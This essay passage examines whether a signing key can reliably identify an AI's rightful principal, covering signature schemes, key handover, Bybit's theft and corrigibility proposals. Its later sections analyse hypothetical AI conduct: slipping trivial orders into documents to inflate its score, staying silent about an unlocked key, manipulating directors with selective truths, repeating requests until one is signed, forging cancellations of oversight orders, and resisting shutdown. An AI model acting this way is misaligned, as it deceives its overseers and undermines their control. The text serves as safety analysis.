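A separate device works better as a gate, because its answer goes straight to the tools and the AI doesn't have to believe it. If the gate stores shared secrets, it is safe from new mathematics, but anyone who steals its memory can forge orders. Storing only a public key removes that risk but leaves the gate vulnerable to a mathematical break in the signature scheme. The lab can require both a tag made with the shared secrets and a signature, so that an attacker would have to steal the memory and also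 break the signature scheme.

### Signatures that need no hardness assumption

*Unconditionally-Secure Digital Signatures* (Chaum and Roijakkers, 1991) describes a scheme that resists unlimited computing power and lets one recipient prove to another that a signature is genuine. Before the signer can sign one bit, every other participant sends the signer many pairs of random numbers, using a method that hides who sent which pair. One number in each pair stands for 0 and the other for 1. To sign a 1, the signer releases all the numbers that stand for 1, and each recipient looks for the ones they sent.

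A forger fails because they don't know the numbers that other participants sent. The signer can't easily produce a signature that one participant accepts and another rejects, because the signer doesn't know whose numbers are whose. If each participant sends m pairs, the probability of error is at most m × 0.65^m. With 100 pairs, this bound is about 2 × 10^-17 for each signed bit.

If each copy of the AI had its own secret numbers, this would stop one copy from forging orders to another. A copy could still forge an order to itself, because it knows the numbers it sent.

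The scheme also needs a fixed group of participants, a reliable broadcast channel that identifies each sender, and a private channel between every two participants on which each is "absolutely sure of the identity of the other". So the AI must already know which channel leads to the board before the scheme starts, which is most of what the lab wanted the key to establish.

In *Unconditionally Secure Signature Schemes Revisited*, Swanson and Stinson (2011) explain that each user of such a scheme needs a different checking algorithm. Two users can therefore disagree about whether the same signature is valid, so the scheme needs rules for resolving disputes and assumptions about whom to trust. These schemes don't fully satisfy the argument's first premise, that the check returns the same bit whoever runs it.

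Quantum signatures also limit what a forger can learn. In the version Daniel Gottesman and Isaac Chuang proposed in 2001, the public key consists of quantum states. A few copies of these states reveal only a limited amount about the secret behind them, and testing a wrong guess can disturb them, so even an AI with unlimited computing power couldn't keep testing guesses against the same key. But the board could hand out only a limited number of copies of the key, and it would have to deliver each one by a route the recipient already trusted. The lab also couldn't duplicate the key when it duplicated the AI, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

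### Requiring several signatures at once

To avoid relying on a single hardness assumption, the lab can have the AI obey an order only if it carries two valid signatures, such as one from SLH-DSA and one from ML-DSA, the lattice scheme. Anyone who could forge the pair could also forge SLH-DSA alone, by generating their own ML-DSA key to complete the pair, and the same argument applies with the schemes swapped. The pair is therefore at least as hard to forge as the stronger of the two schemes.

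Suppose two signature schemes each have a 5% chance of being broken in the next twenty years. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. An additional 1% chance of a discovery that broke both, such as a fast algorithm showing that P equals NP, would raise that to about 1.25%. Most of the risk would then come from the shared cause, so adding a third or fourth signature would hardly reduce the total.

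The two signature schemes should therefore share as few weaknesses as possible. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break both RSA and ECDSA, and advances in the study of structured lattices could weaken both ML-DSA and FN-DSA. Even a hash-based scheme shares a dependency with ML-DSA, a lattice scheme that also uses a hash function. The lab should also have different people write the two checking programs, or the same bug might make both accept blank signatures.

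Requiring two signatures makes it easier to lose control by accident. If the board has a 1% chance of losing each secret key, it has about a 2% chance of being locked out. If the AI accepted either signature alone, that chance would drop to 0.01%, but a forger would need to break only one scheme. The best rule depends on how much harm a forged order would do. Publishing the model's weights should need both signatures, while either one might be enough for a shutdown.

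### Handing over to a new key

A combination can still weaken over time, so the lab will eventually want to change keys. The usual method is to authorise the new key with the old one. The board uses the old key to sign a message that contains the new public key and tells the AI to verify orders with it from then on. The AI checks the signature, stores the new key and deletes the old one.

Suppose the board signs this handover on 1 June, and a thousand copies of the AI install the new key over the following week. If somebody breaks the old scheme, the consequences depend on when they do it.

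If the break comes in May, the forger can sign a handover to a key of their own. That handover and the board's both pass the check, so the AI has no cryptographic reason to prefer the board's. If it accepts whichever arrives first, the forger can send theirs before June. A forged handover is worse than an ordinary forged order because the AI then deletes the old key and rejects everything the board signs afterwards, so one forgery gives the forger permanent control.

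If the old key is broken on 3 June, perhaps 600 copies of the AI have switched to the new key and 400 haven't. The forger can take over those 400. The lab then has two groups of AIs with different principals, each following its rule correctly.

If the old key is broken a year later, all the copies will have switched, and a message forged with that key won't affect them. But the lab may have a backup from May that still trusts the old key. If an engineer restores it, the forger can send it a false handover dated 31 May, which appears to predate the board's.

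A trusted timestamping service can expose the false date. It keeps a public log in which each entry contains a hash of a message and a hash of the previous entry. If many people keep copies of the latest hash, nobody can insert a backdated entry unnoticed. The log shows the board's handover on 1 June and the forger's a year later, so the restored backup can accept the earlier one. The same rule protects the 400 copies on 3 June if they check the log before accepting any handover.

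Timestamps don't help if the break came in May. The forger can put the false handover in the log that same month, with a correct date, because the log shows when a message existed but doesn't show who wrote it. If the break became public only in August, the AI would also have to decide how far back to distrust old signatures. And to recognise the genuine log, it needs another credential, which can also become insecure over time.

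### When the old key can't vouch for the new one

After a break like the one in May, the AI can't use the old key to determine which of the two new keys belongs to the board. It could look at company records, ask the directors in person, or consider which handover makes more sense given what it knows about the lab. All of these require some idea of who the board is apart from its key, which the key was meant to make unnecessary.

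The lab's engineers could install the right key by hand. That works for a gate, which doesn't need to identify them, but an AI that cares about following its principal would need a reason to let them. If it lets anyone with access to its servers change the key, then physical access is its real credential. Under NIST's signature standard, users likewise need assurance of the signer's identity that is separate from the mathematical check.

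The lab could postpone the problem by giving the AI a second public key at the beginning, from a different family of schemes, and letting only that key authorise replacements. SLH-DSA would suit this job well, because the board would use the key so rarely that large signatures wouldn't matter. The lab could even give the AI only a hash of the spare public key, so that an attacker would have nothing else to study until the board needed it. A forger who broke the everyday scheme in May could then issue false orders but couldn't replace the key. This is a considerable improvement, but the AI would ultimately rely on the spare key to identify the board, and if that key failed before the board replaced it, there would be no cryptographic fallback.

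### Replacing keys early

The best reply to the circularity is that a careful lab avoids it by replacing each scheme while it is still sound, using each key to authenticate the next. NIST reviews the SLH-DSA standard every five years because it expects science and technology to change. A lab could in principle keep making these replacements for as long as it exists.

Replacing a key before it fails works well when schemes weaken slowly. A lab that follows government dates for abandoning RSA, for example, should have plenty of time to switch to a new key. Replacing a key with another from the same scheme also limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it doesn't protect against a break in the scheme's mathematics.

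Replacing schemes on a regular schedule helps much less against sudden discoveries. Suppose every scheme has a 1% chance each year of being broken by a secret attack. Over fifty years, the chance that whichever scheme the lab is using gets broken at some point is about 40%, whether the lab replaces its scheme every year or never. New schemes may be riskier, because fewer people have studied them. To do better, the board has to learn about an attack before anyone uses it against the lab.

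Warning of a weakness will sometimes come in time to replace a key. In June 2026, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack more than three weeks before publishing it. After the US government's warning in December, The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reported that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. A lab could respond by moving to one of those standards. But in both cases, the information came from AI companies that had chosen to share it.

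The board can also detect forged orders if the AI reports every order it accepts, since the board will notice any it didn't sign. The AI can announce each handover and wait thirty days before switching, which gives the board time to object with the spare key. These precautions should work against an outside forger as long as the AI reports honestly.

Plans to replace a key before it fails work less well if the AI is the first to find a way to break the signature scheme. The board could sign a standing order telling the AI to report any attack on the scheme, and an AI that follows signed orders should comply. But once the AI has such an attack, it can also forge an order cancelling the standing order.

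## When the key and the rightful principal come apart

Even if nobody, including the AI, can forge a signature, the lab's argument still depends on its fourth premise, that whoever controls the secret key is the intended principal. No theorem about signatures covers this premise, because the device holding the key can pass to someone else without the key changing.

### A key that speaks for someone

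One way to make the premise true is to define the principal as the key. *SDSI* (Rivest and Lampson, 1996) does this in a design for controlling who may use which files and services on a network. Its principals are public keys, and the system does not need the concept of a person or a company. People control the matching secret keys, so Rivest and Lampson call the keys "proxies" for them.

Under this definition the fourth premise can't fail, but it no longer concerns the board. If a thief takes the board's device, the key stays the same, so the principal hasn't changed. Somebody still has to connect keys with people, and Rivest and Lampson want users to do that by hand. A user would read a free-form description of a key's owner, perhaps look at a photo, and decide whether to accept the key. Rivest and Lampson consider human judgement necessary for this and expect a typical user to do it only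 5 to 20 times.

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, had given keys a more modest role. In their theory, people, machines and organisations can all be principals, but a person can't address a program directly. The person's words have to travel through a channel, such as a keyboard, a wire or a key that makes signatures. A relation called "speaks for" connects channels to principals. A speaks for B if, whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. The lab's rule then becomes a short deduction:

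1. The key speaks for the board.
2. The key says "resume the project".
3. Therefore the board says "resume the project".

A valid signature shows that the key signed the instruction, but not that the key speaks for the board. Under Lampson and colleagues' handoff rule, the AI can conclude that the key speaks for the board if the board says so, or if somebody who already speaks for the board does. That statement also has to arrive through a channel, and the AI needs a reason to trust that channel, so the chain has to start with an assumption. Here, the lab assumes that the engineers who installed the public key got it from the board.

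The word "says" also means less here than in ordinary English. Lampson and colleagues explain that "A says" means only that we can proceed as though A had made the statement. A may be absent and may never have seen it. This convention is sensible for opening files, but an AI ordered in the board's name to publish its own weights has more reason to care whether the board ever saw the order.

*Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000) describes what can happen when people forget that they are only assuming a key's owner made the signatures. PKI, or public-key infrastructure, uses certificates to link public keys to names. Cryptographers use the term "non-repudiation" to mean that nobody else can forge a person's signature. Companies that sold certificates gave the term a legal meaning and lobbied for laws that would stop people from disowning signatures made with their keys. Under some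 such laws, including those of Utah and Washington, the owner of an approved key was responsible for whatever it signed, even if a virus had done the signing. By contrast, if a credit-card customer disputed a telephone order, the merchant had to prove that the customer had placed it. An AI that obeys the board's key similarly treats every order signed with it as the board's, even if someone else did the signing.

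Owners also lend their keys. Shapiro (2025), in *A thought on principals*, suggested to other security engineers that the principal in a system could be the set of permissions a user gets by logging in. Alan Karp replied that this doesn't work if people can share their login details, because the records then show whom to hold responsible but not who acted. Karp added that nobody can prevent such sharing, since people who aren't allowed to delegate a permission will share their credentials instead. A director who gives an assistant the code to the signing device is sharing credentials in this way.

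### Any holder, or the board?

The instruction "obey whoever holds the key" is ambiguous in a way that philosophers of language have studied. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, distinguishes two uses of a phrase like "Smith's murderer". In the attributive use, somebody who finds Smith's body and doesn't know who killed him might say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning whoever did it. In the referential use, somebody who watches Jones behave oddly at his trial for the murder might say the same words about Jones. The description then serves only to pick out a person, and a name would do as well.

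The difference matters when nobody fits the description. If Smith in fact killed himself, the speaker beside the body has called nobody insane, but the speaker at the trial has still said something about Jones.

Orders work the same way. If I ask for "the book on the table" and the book I have in mind is beside the table, you can still bring me the right one. But if I ask because I have heard that someone put a book on my antique table, where nothing should go, only a book that is on the table will do.

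On the attributive reading of the lab's rule, a thief who takes the device becomes the principal, and an AI that obeys the thief makes no mistake. On the referential reading, the lab used the key to refer to the board, so the board is still the principal after the theft. The two readings require the same behaviour as long as the board has its key.

The wording of the rule can't settle which reading is right. Donnellan argues that the same sentence can have either use, depending on the speaker's purpose on that occasion. The lab's belief that the board would hold the key doesn't settle it either, because people can use a description attributively even when they believe a particular person fits it. So the AI has to know what the lab intended.

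The lab wants the AI to obey the board, whoever its lawful members are. Neither reading quite fits, since the lab doesn't want the AI to obey just any holder, or to obey the same seven people for ever when directors can resign. SDSI offers two ways to represent an office like this, and Rivest and Lampson point out that they differ in who controls who fills it. A hospital's head nurse could have a special key for the job, or an administrator could keep a group called "head nurse" and decide whose key belongs in it.

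If the board passes a device from hand to hand, each holder chooses the next, and a departing director who gives it to a friend has in effect appointed the friend. The company secretary could prevent this by keeping a signed list of the directors' keys, but the AI would then have to trust the secretary.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without forging a signature or stealing a signing key. The Associated Press (2025) described it as one of the largest publicly known cryptocurrency thefts, and the FBI (2025) said North Korea was responsible.

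Bybit kept the money in a wallet that paid out only when several authorised people had signed. On 21 February, the signers meant to approve a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, on the site of Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The page showed the routine transfer but sent a different transaction to the devices that held the signers' keys. Those devices displayed it in a form that is hard to interpret, and the signers approved it. The transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, which they used to empty the wallet.

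Most of what the lab worries about worked as intended here. The signatures were genuine, the signers had the authority to sign, and the signature check was correct. The Ethereum network's computers, which checked the signatures, did what a key-based pointer would have an AI do. A stronger signature scheme would not have stopped the transaction. Neither would a gate that compared the transaction with what the signers had signed, because they had signed the wrong transaction.

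Ellison and Schneier had described this kind of attack 25 years earlier. They asked whether an infected computer could get a secure device to sign something its owner didn't intend, and warned that an attacker could show the owner one document for approval and send the device a different one to sign.

Limiting the damage also required more than checking signatures. The thieves spread the money over thousands of addresses, and the FBI encouraged exchanges and other companies to block transactions from those addresses. These transactions had valid signatures, made with the thieves' own keys, so to block them someone had to know whose money it was.

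### Why the holders are easier to attack than the key

If the best possible attack on a signature scheme takes 2^128 steps, a more capable AI needs 2^128 steps too. There is no such guaranteed minimum for attacks on the people and software around the key. Doubling the length of the board's key doesn't make its directors more attentive.

Secret keys are stored on devices that have bugs, and AI is getting better at finding bugs. A Claude model found the bug that made wolfSSL accept blank signatures. Ellison and Schneier point out that a key has a theft lifetime as well as a cryptographic one. The theft lifetime depends on how well the owner protects the key, how exposed it is, and how much attackers want it. Thieves would badly want a key that controlled a very capable AI, so its theft lifetime might be short even if the cryptography were never broken.

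Signers are easier to deceive when orders are harder to understand. Bybit's signers had to interpret only one transaction and failed. A board that has to approve a 400-page research plan will probably read only a two-page summary, which the AI may well have written, even though the board's signature covers the whole plan.

An AI that knows the directors well can persuade them without making a false statement, by choosing which true facts to mention, to whom and when. If this works, the directors understand the order, agree with it and sign it, so nothing is forged.

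An AI can also improve its chance of getting a harmful request signed by asking repeatedly. Suppose the directors have an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful request. If the AI makes a hundred such requests, the probability that the board signs at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Someone who tries to guess a signature a hundred times, with a 2^-128 chance each time, still has practically no chance of success.

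This can happen even if the AI doesn't want to harm anyone. If people have rewarded it for producing plans that the board approves, it may have learned to write optimistic summaries.

### What an AI gains from its own orders

The exact form of an AI's goal partly determines whether it would try to influence what the board signs. Suppose the board has just signed a difficult order, which the AI has a 60% chance of carrying out. The AI could slip a hundred trivial orders, such as "print today's date", into the appendix of the next document the board signs. If it did, there would be a 10% chance that somebody would notice and switch it off before it had done anything.

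The AI has also noticed that the board keeps its signing device in an unlocked drawer. Unless the AI warns the board, there is a 2% chance that a thief will take the device and sign ten easy orders. The table shows the AI's expected score for three possible goals:

| Goal | Score if it leaves the appendix alone | Score if it slips in the orders | Change in score from a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
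| Have as many signed orders fulfilled as possible | 0.6 | 90.54 | −0.2 |
| Carry out the orders it has already received | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Carry out what the board means | 0.6 | 0.54 | +0.2 |

An AI with the first goal gets a point for every signed order it fulfils. Slipping in the trivial orders gives it 0.9 × (100 + 0.6), or 90.54 points. It scores higher if it doesn't warn the board about the drawer, because the thief's ten orders are worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

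An AI that cares only about the orders it already has gets nothing from the extra ones, and the risk of a shutdown reduces its score to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But it also has no reason to mention the drawer.

The AI in the last row gains a point for each order it carries out that the board meant and loses a point for each one the board didn't mean. It would ignore the orders in the appendix. If it can't distinguish the thief's orders from the board's, the theft would lower its expected score by 0.2 points, so it has a reason to guard the key. This works only because its goal refers to the board. An AI that deferred to the intentions of whoever signed the orders would obey the thief, since the thief intends every order.

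Research on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that rewards it, has similarly found that the incentive to tamper depends on the form of the agent's goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that could rewrite its own reward function. The agent gains by installing a function that gives higher rewards if it judges its plans by the function it will have later, but not if it judges them by the one it has now. The agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analysed might decide that people liked the sending of the reward. Similarly, an AI that is taught by example that fulfilling signed orders is good could conclude that it should bring about more signed orders.

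Small changes to a goal can create new problems. Suppose the lab deducts a point for each signed order the AI fails to carry out and gives it nothing for success. The AI no longer gains from trivial orders, but it expects to lose 0.4 points on an order like the difficult one, so it gains by preventing the board from signing more like it.

An AI that cares only about its existing orders might also get the board to sign an amendment to the difficult one, so that any attempt counts as success. If this has a 90% chance of working and otherwise leads to a shutdown, the AI's expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a possible remedy for the related case of a shutdown button. The designers compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not somebody presses the button. The lab's AI would then expect 0.6 with or without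 the amendment and would have no reason to seek one. But it would also have no reason to make sure the board's amendments reached it.

### Making people the target

Max Harms rejects using a key as the target. For Harms, the principal is a specific person or group, not "whoever happens to have some code or passphrase". Harms's proposed AI should be honest with its principal and avoid manipulating them. Neither requirement makes sense for an input channel, which has no beliefs or wishes for an AI to distort.

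Harms admits that identifying the principal is one of the weaker points of the proposal. The AI has to judge how likely an instruction is to come from the right person, and attackers may disguise themselves. Harms would therefore keep a powerful AI in a secure setting until it was very good at telling people apart.

Harms guesses, with low confidence, that some mistakes about the principal would be easier to correct than others, assuming the AI's goal is otherwise right. An AI that thinks everyone is its principal would shut down when its developers asked. If an AI obeyed Alice when its designers meant the consensus of Alice, Bob and Carol, Alice could tell it to shut down for repairs, but the others would have to hope that she did. An AI that takes its principal to be a wiser, future Alice is more worrying, because it may resist when the present Alice tries to switch it off, so that it survives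 to serve the future one.

An ontological crisis could also leave an AI without a principal, because, as Harms notes, its new world model might no longer keep track of personal identity. Making all of humanity the principal might reduce that risk, but Harms thinks such an AI should stay in a secure environment, away from people who would misuse it. The signature check doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity, so a lab might reasonably want a key even if it agreed with Harms about the target.

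Coercion is hard to handle even for an AI that knows who its principal is. In one of Harms's examples, an intruder holds the principal at gunpoint, and the principal tells the AI to shut down so that the intruder can change whom it serves. If the AI obeys, it probably hands control to the intruder. If it refuses, it disobeys a direct order and may get the principal shot. Harms isn't sure what it should do. Potham and Harms plan to test models for gradual manipulation of the principal and for how they handle unclear authority, but scoring such tests requires knowing the right answer.

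In a reply to Harms, Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that an AI might be able to point a robot arm at the right person and still misjudge what counts as that person's own will. He imagines a sequence of images, like those in the novel *Snow Crash*, that changes the preferences of anyone who sees them. One AI might regard a principal who had seen the images as a damaged version of the real one. Another might decide that its principal now has different wishes. The two AIs would behave identically until they were clever enough to find such images, so tests on weaker versions wouldn't reveal which kind the lab had built.

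An AI that is too quick to dismiss a change of mind as manipulation will stop recognising its principal's authority, and nobody will be able to correct it. But if it is too slow to do so, it can steer its principal towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. In the example with the appendix, this would bring back the 90.54 points. An AI that persuaded the board, at the same 10% risk, to sincerely want a hundred trivial things would score a point for each, because the board would mean every order.

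Herreshoff doesn't think this dooms the approach, which seems to need fewer philosophical answers than building an AI with good values of its own. But Herreshoff doubts that people can leave the AI to decide what counts as manipulation. A key wouldn't settle that either, since the check also returns 1 for a manipulated director's signature.

### Dividing and revoking keys

A defender of keys could reply that the lab was careless to give the board only one device. The lab could instead give each of the seven directors a key and require four signatures on every order. SDSI has a notation for such thresholds, and Lampson and colleagues' logic lets two principals jointly speak for a third when neither could alone.

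Suppose each director has a 5% chance each year of having their key stolen. If the board relies on one key, its annual risk is 1 in 20. If orders require four of seven keys and thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get enough keys in a year is about 1 in 5,000. The board can also lose up to three keys and still give orders.

Another option is to divide one secret key into shares, using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42. The board picks a random number, say 17, and uses the line 42 + 17x. One director gets the value at x = 1, which is 59, another gets the value at x = 2, which is 76, and a third gets the value at x = 3, which is 93. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 42. If the board does the arithmetic modulo a prime, such as 101, a single share reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible secret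 lies on some line through that share. Using a cubic curve instead of a line would require four directors to recover the secret.

Combining the shares creates a complete key that somebody could steal. Newer methods avoid this by letting the holders sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

Bybit also required several signatures, but one altered web page deceived all the signers. As with pairs of signature schemes, a shared weakness outweighs the independent ones. If a single trick has a 1% chance each year of fooling four directors, the 1 in 5,000 risk from independent failures hardly matters. The directors should review orders on separate systems from different suppliers, and the most dangerous orders should take effect only after a delay, so that any director can object. If all seven directors rely on the same AI to explain what they are signing, they are almost as vulnerable as Bybit's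 signers were.

The board also needs a way to revoke a stolen key. In SDSI, a user can report the theft to a service that lists compromised keys, and can sign the report with the stolen key. A thief has little reason to sign such a report, because he would lose the use of the key. A vandal might still do it to leave the AI without a principal.

A report that a key was stolen may never reach the AI, so Lampson and colleagues give each credential an expiry date and require two sources to agree that it is valid. One source is very secure and issues long-lasting statements, while the other is always available and issues statements that expire quickly. For example, the board could sign a statement once a year that a key is good, and the company secretary's server could confirm it every morning. If the board revoked the key, the server would stop confirming it and the AI would stop obeying it within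 a day. Hackers who took over the server could delay the revocation, but they couldn't give the AI orders.

This arrangement would let an AI avoid an unwelcome order by blocking the morning message, so the lab should probably exempt shutdown orders. Revocation also works only if somebody notices the theft, which is harder when the thief copies the key and leaves the original in place. After revoking a key, the board still has to introduce a new one, with all the difficulties of key replacement.

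### The signature as evidence

These precautions make a signature better evidence of what the board wants, and a lab could have its AI treat it only as evidence. Suppose the AI receives a validly signed order to publish its weights. Beforehand, it thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the board would give such an order this year, and a 1 in 500 chance that somebody would get one signed by stealing the keys or tricking the directors. The signature rules out anyone who could do neither, but it would be valid in both of these cases, so the order has a one in three chance of being genuine.

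The AI could then telephone the directors and ask them to describe what they signed. Suppose they would confirm a genuine order 95% of the time, and an attacker could get a false confirmation 1% of the time. A confirmation would then raise the probability that the order is genuine to about 98%. If attackers could get a false confirmation 30% of the time by imitating the directors' voices, a confirmation would raise it to only 61%.

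A good reason to keep the key is that AI is making voices, faces and writing styles easier to imitate, while a signature stays just as hard to forge until somebody breaks the scheme. An impostor who can imitate a director's voice perfectly still needs the keys, or directors who will sign.

Weighing evidence gives the AI some discretion, which it could abuse. An AI that didn't want to follow an order might decide that the directors had sounded nervous on the phone, and refuse on those grounds. The lab can limit this by deciding in advance what evidence each kind of order requires. Publishing the weights, for example, might require four signatures, a call to each signer and a month's delay.

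Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude doesn't use keys, but it also requires stronger evidence when the risk is higher. Claude can be less suspicious than usual of unverified messages attributed to Anthropic when they ask it to be more cautious, because it would follow many such requests even from an ordinary user. If Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, try to escape, or resist shutdown or retraining.

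An AI that simply obeyed a key would cooperate fully with a thief who stole both its weights and the board's key, whereas Claude is supposed to stop working for the thief. If a fire destroyed every copy of the key, the key-following AI would ignore its rightful principal, but Claude could still accept instructions from Anthropic's official processes if it could recognise them.

Neither approach gives much protection against a thief who can modify the stolen model. Ellison and Schneier warn that a computer that checks certificates needs protection even though it holds no secrets, because an attacker who adds a public key to its trusted list can issue certificates that the computer will accept. The thief could likewise replace the board's public key in the AI, or retrain the model until it no longer followed the constitution.

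Claude also has to judge, from inside conversations that other people control, whether it has been stolen. A thief could tell it that nothing was wrong, and a prankster could tell it that it had been stolen. Anthropic could help by signing a fresh statement that a particular copy of Claude is running with Anthropic's permission. A thief couldn't produce this statement without Anthropic's key, and a copy that had the statement would have good reason to ignore a prankster.
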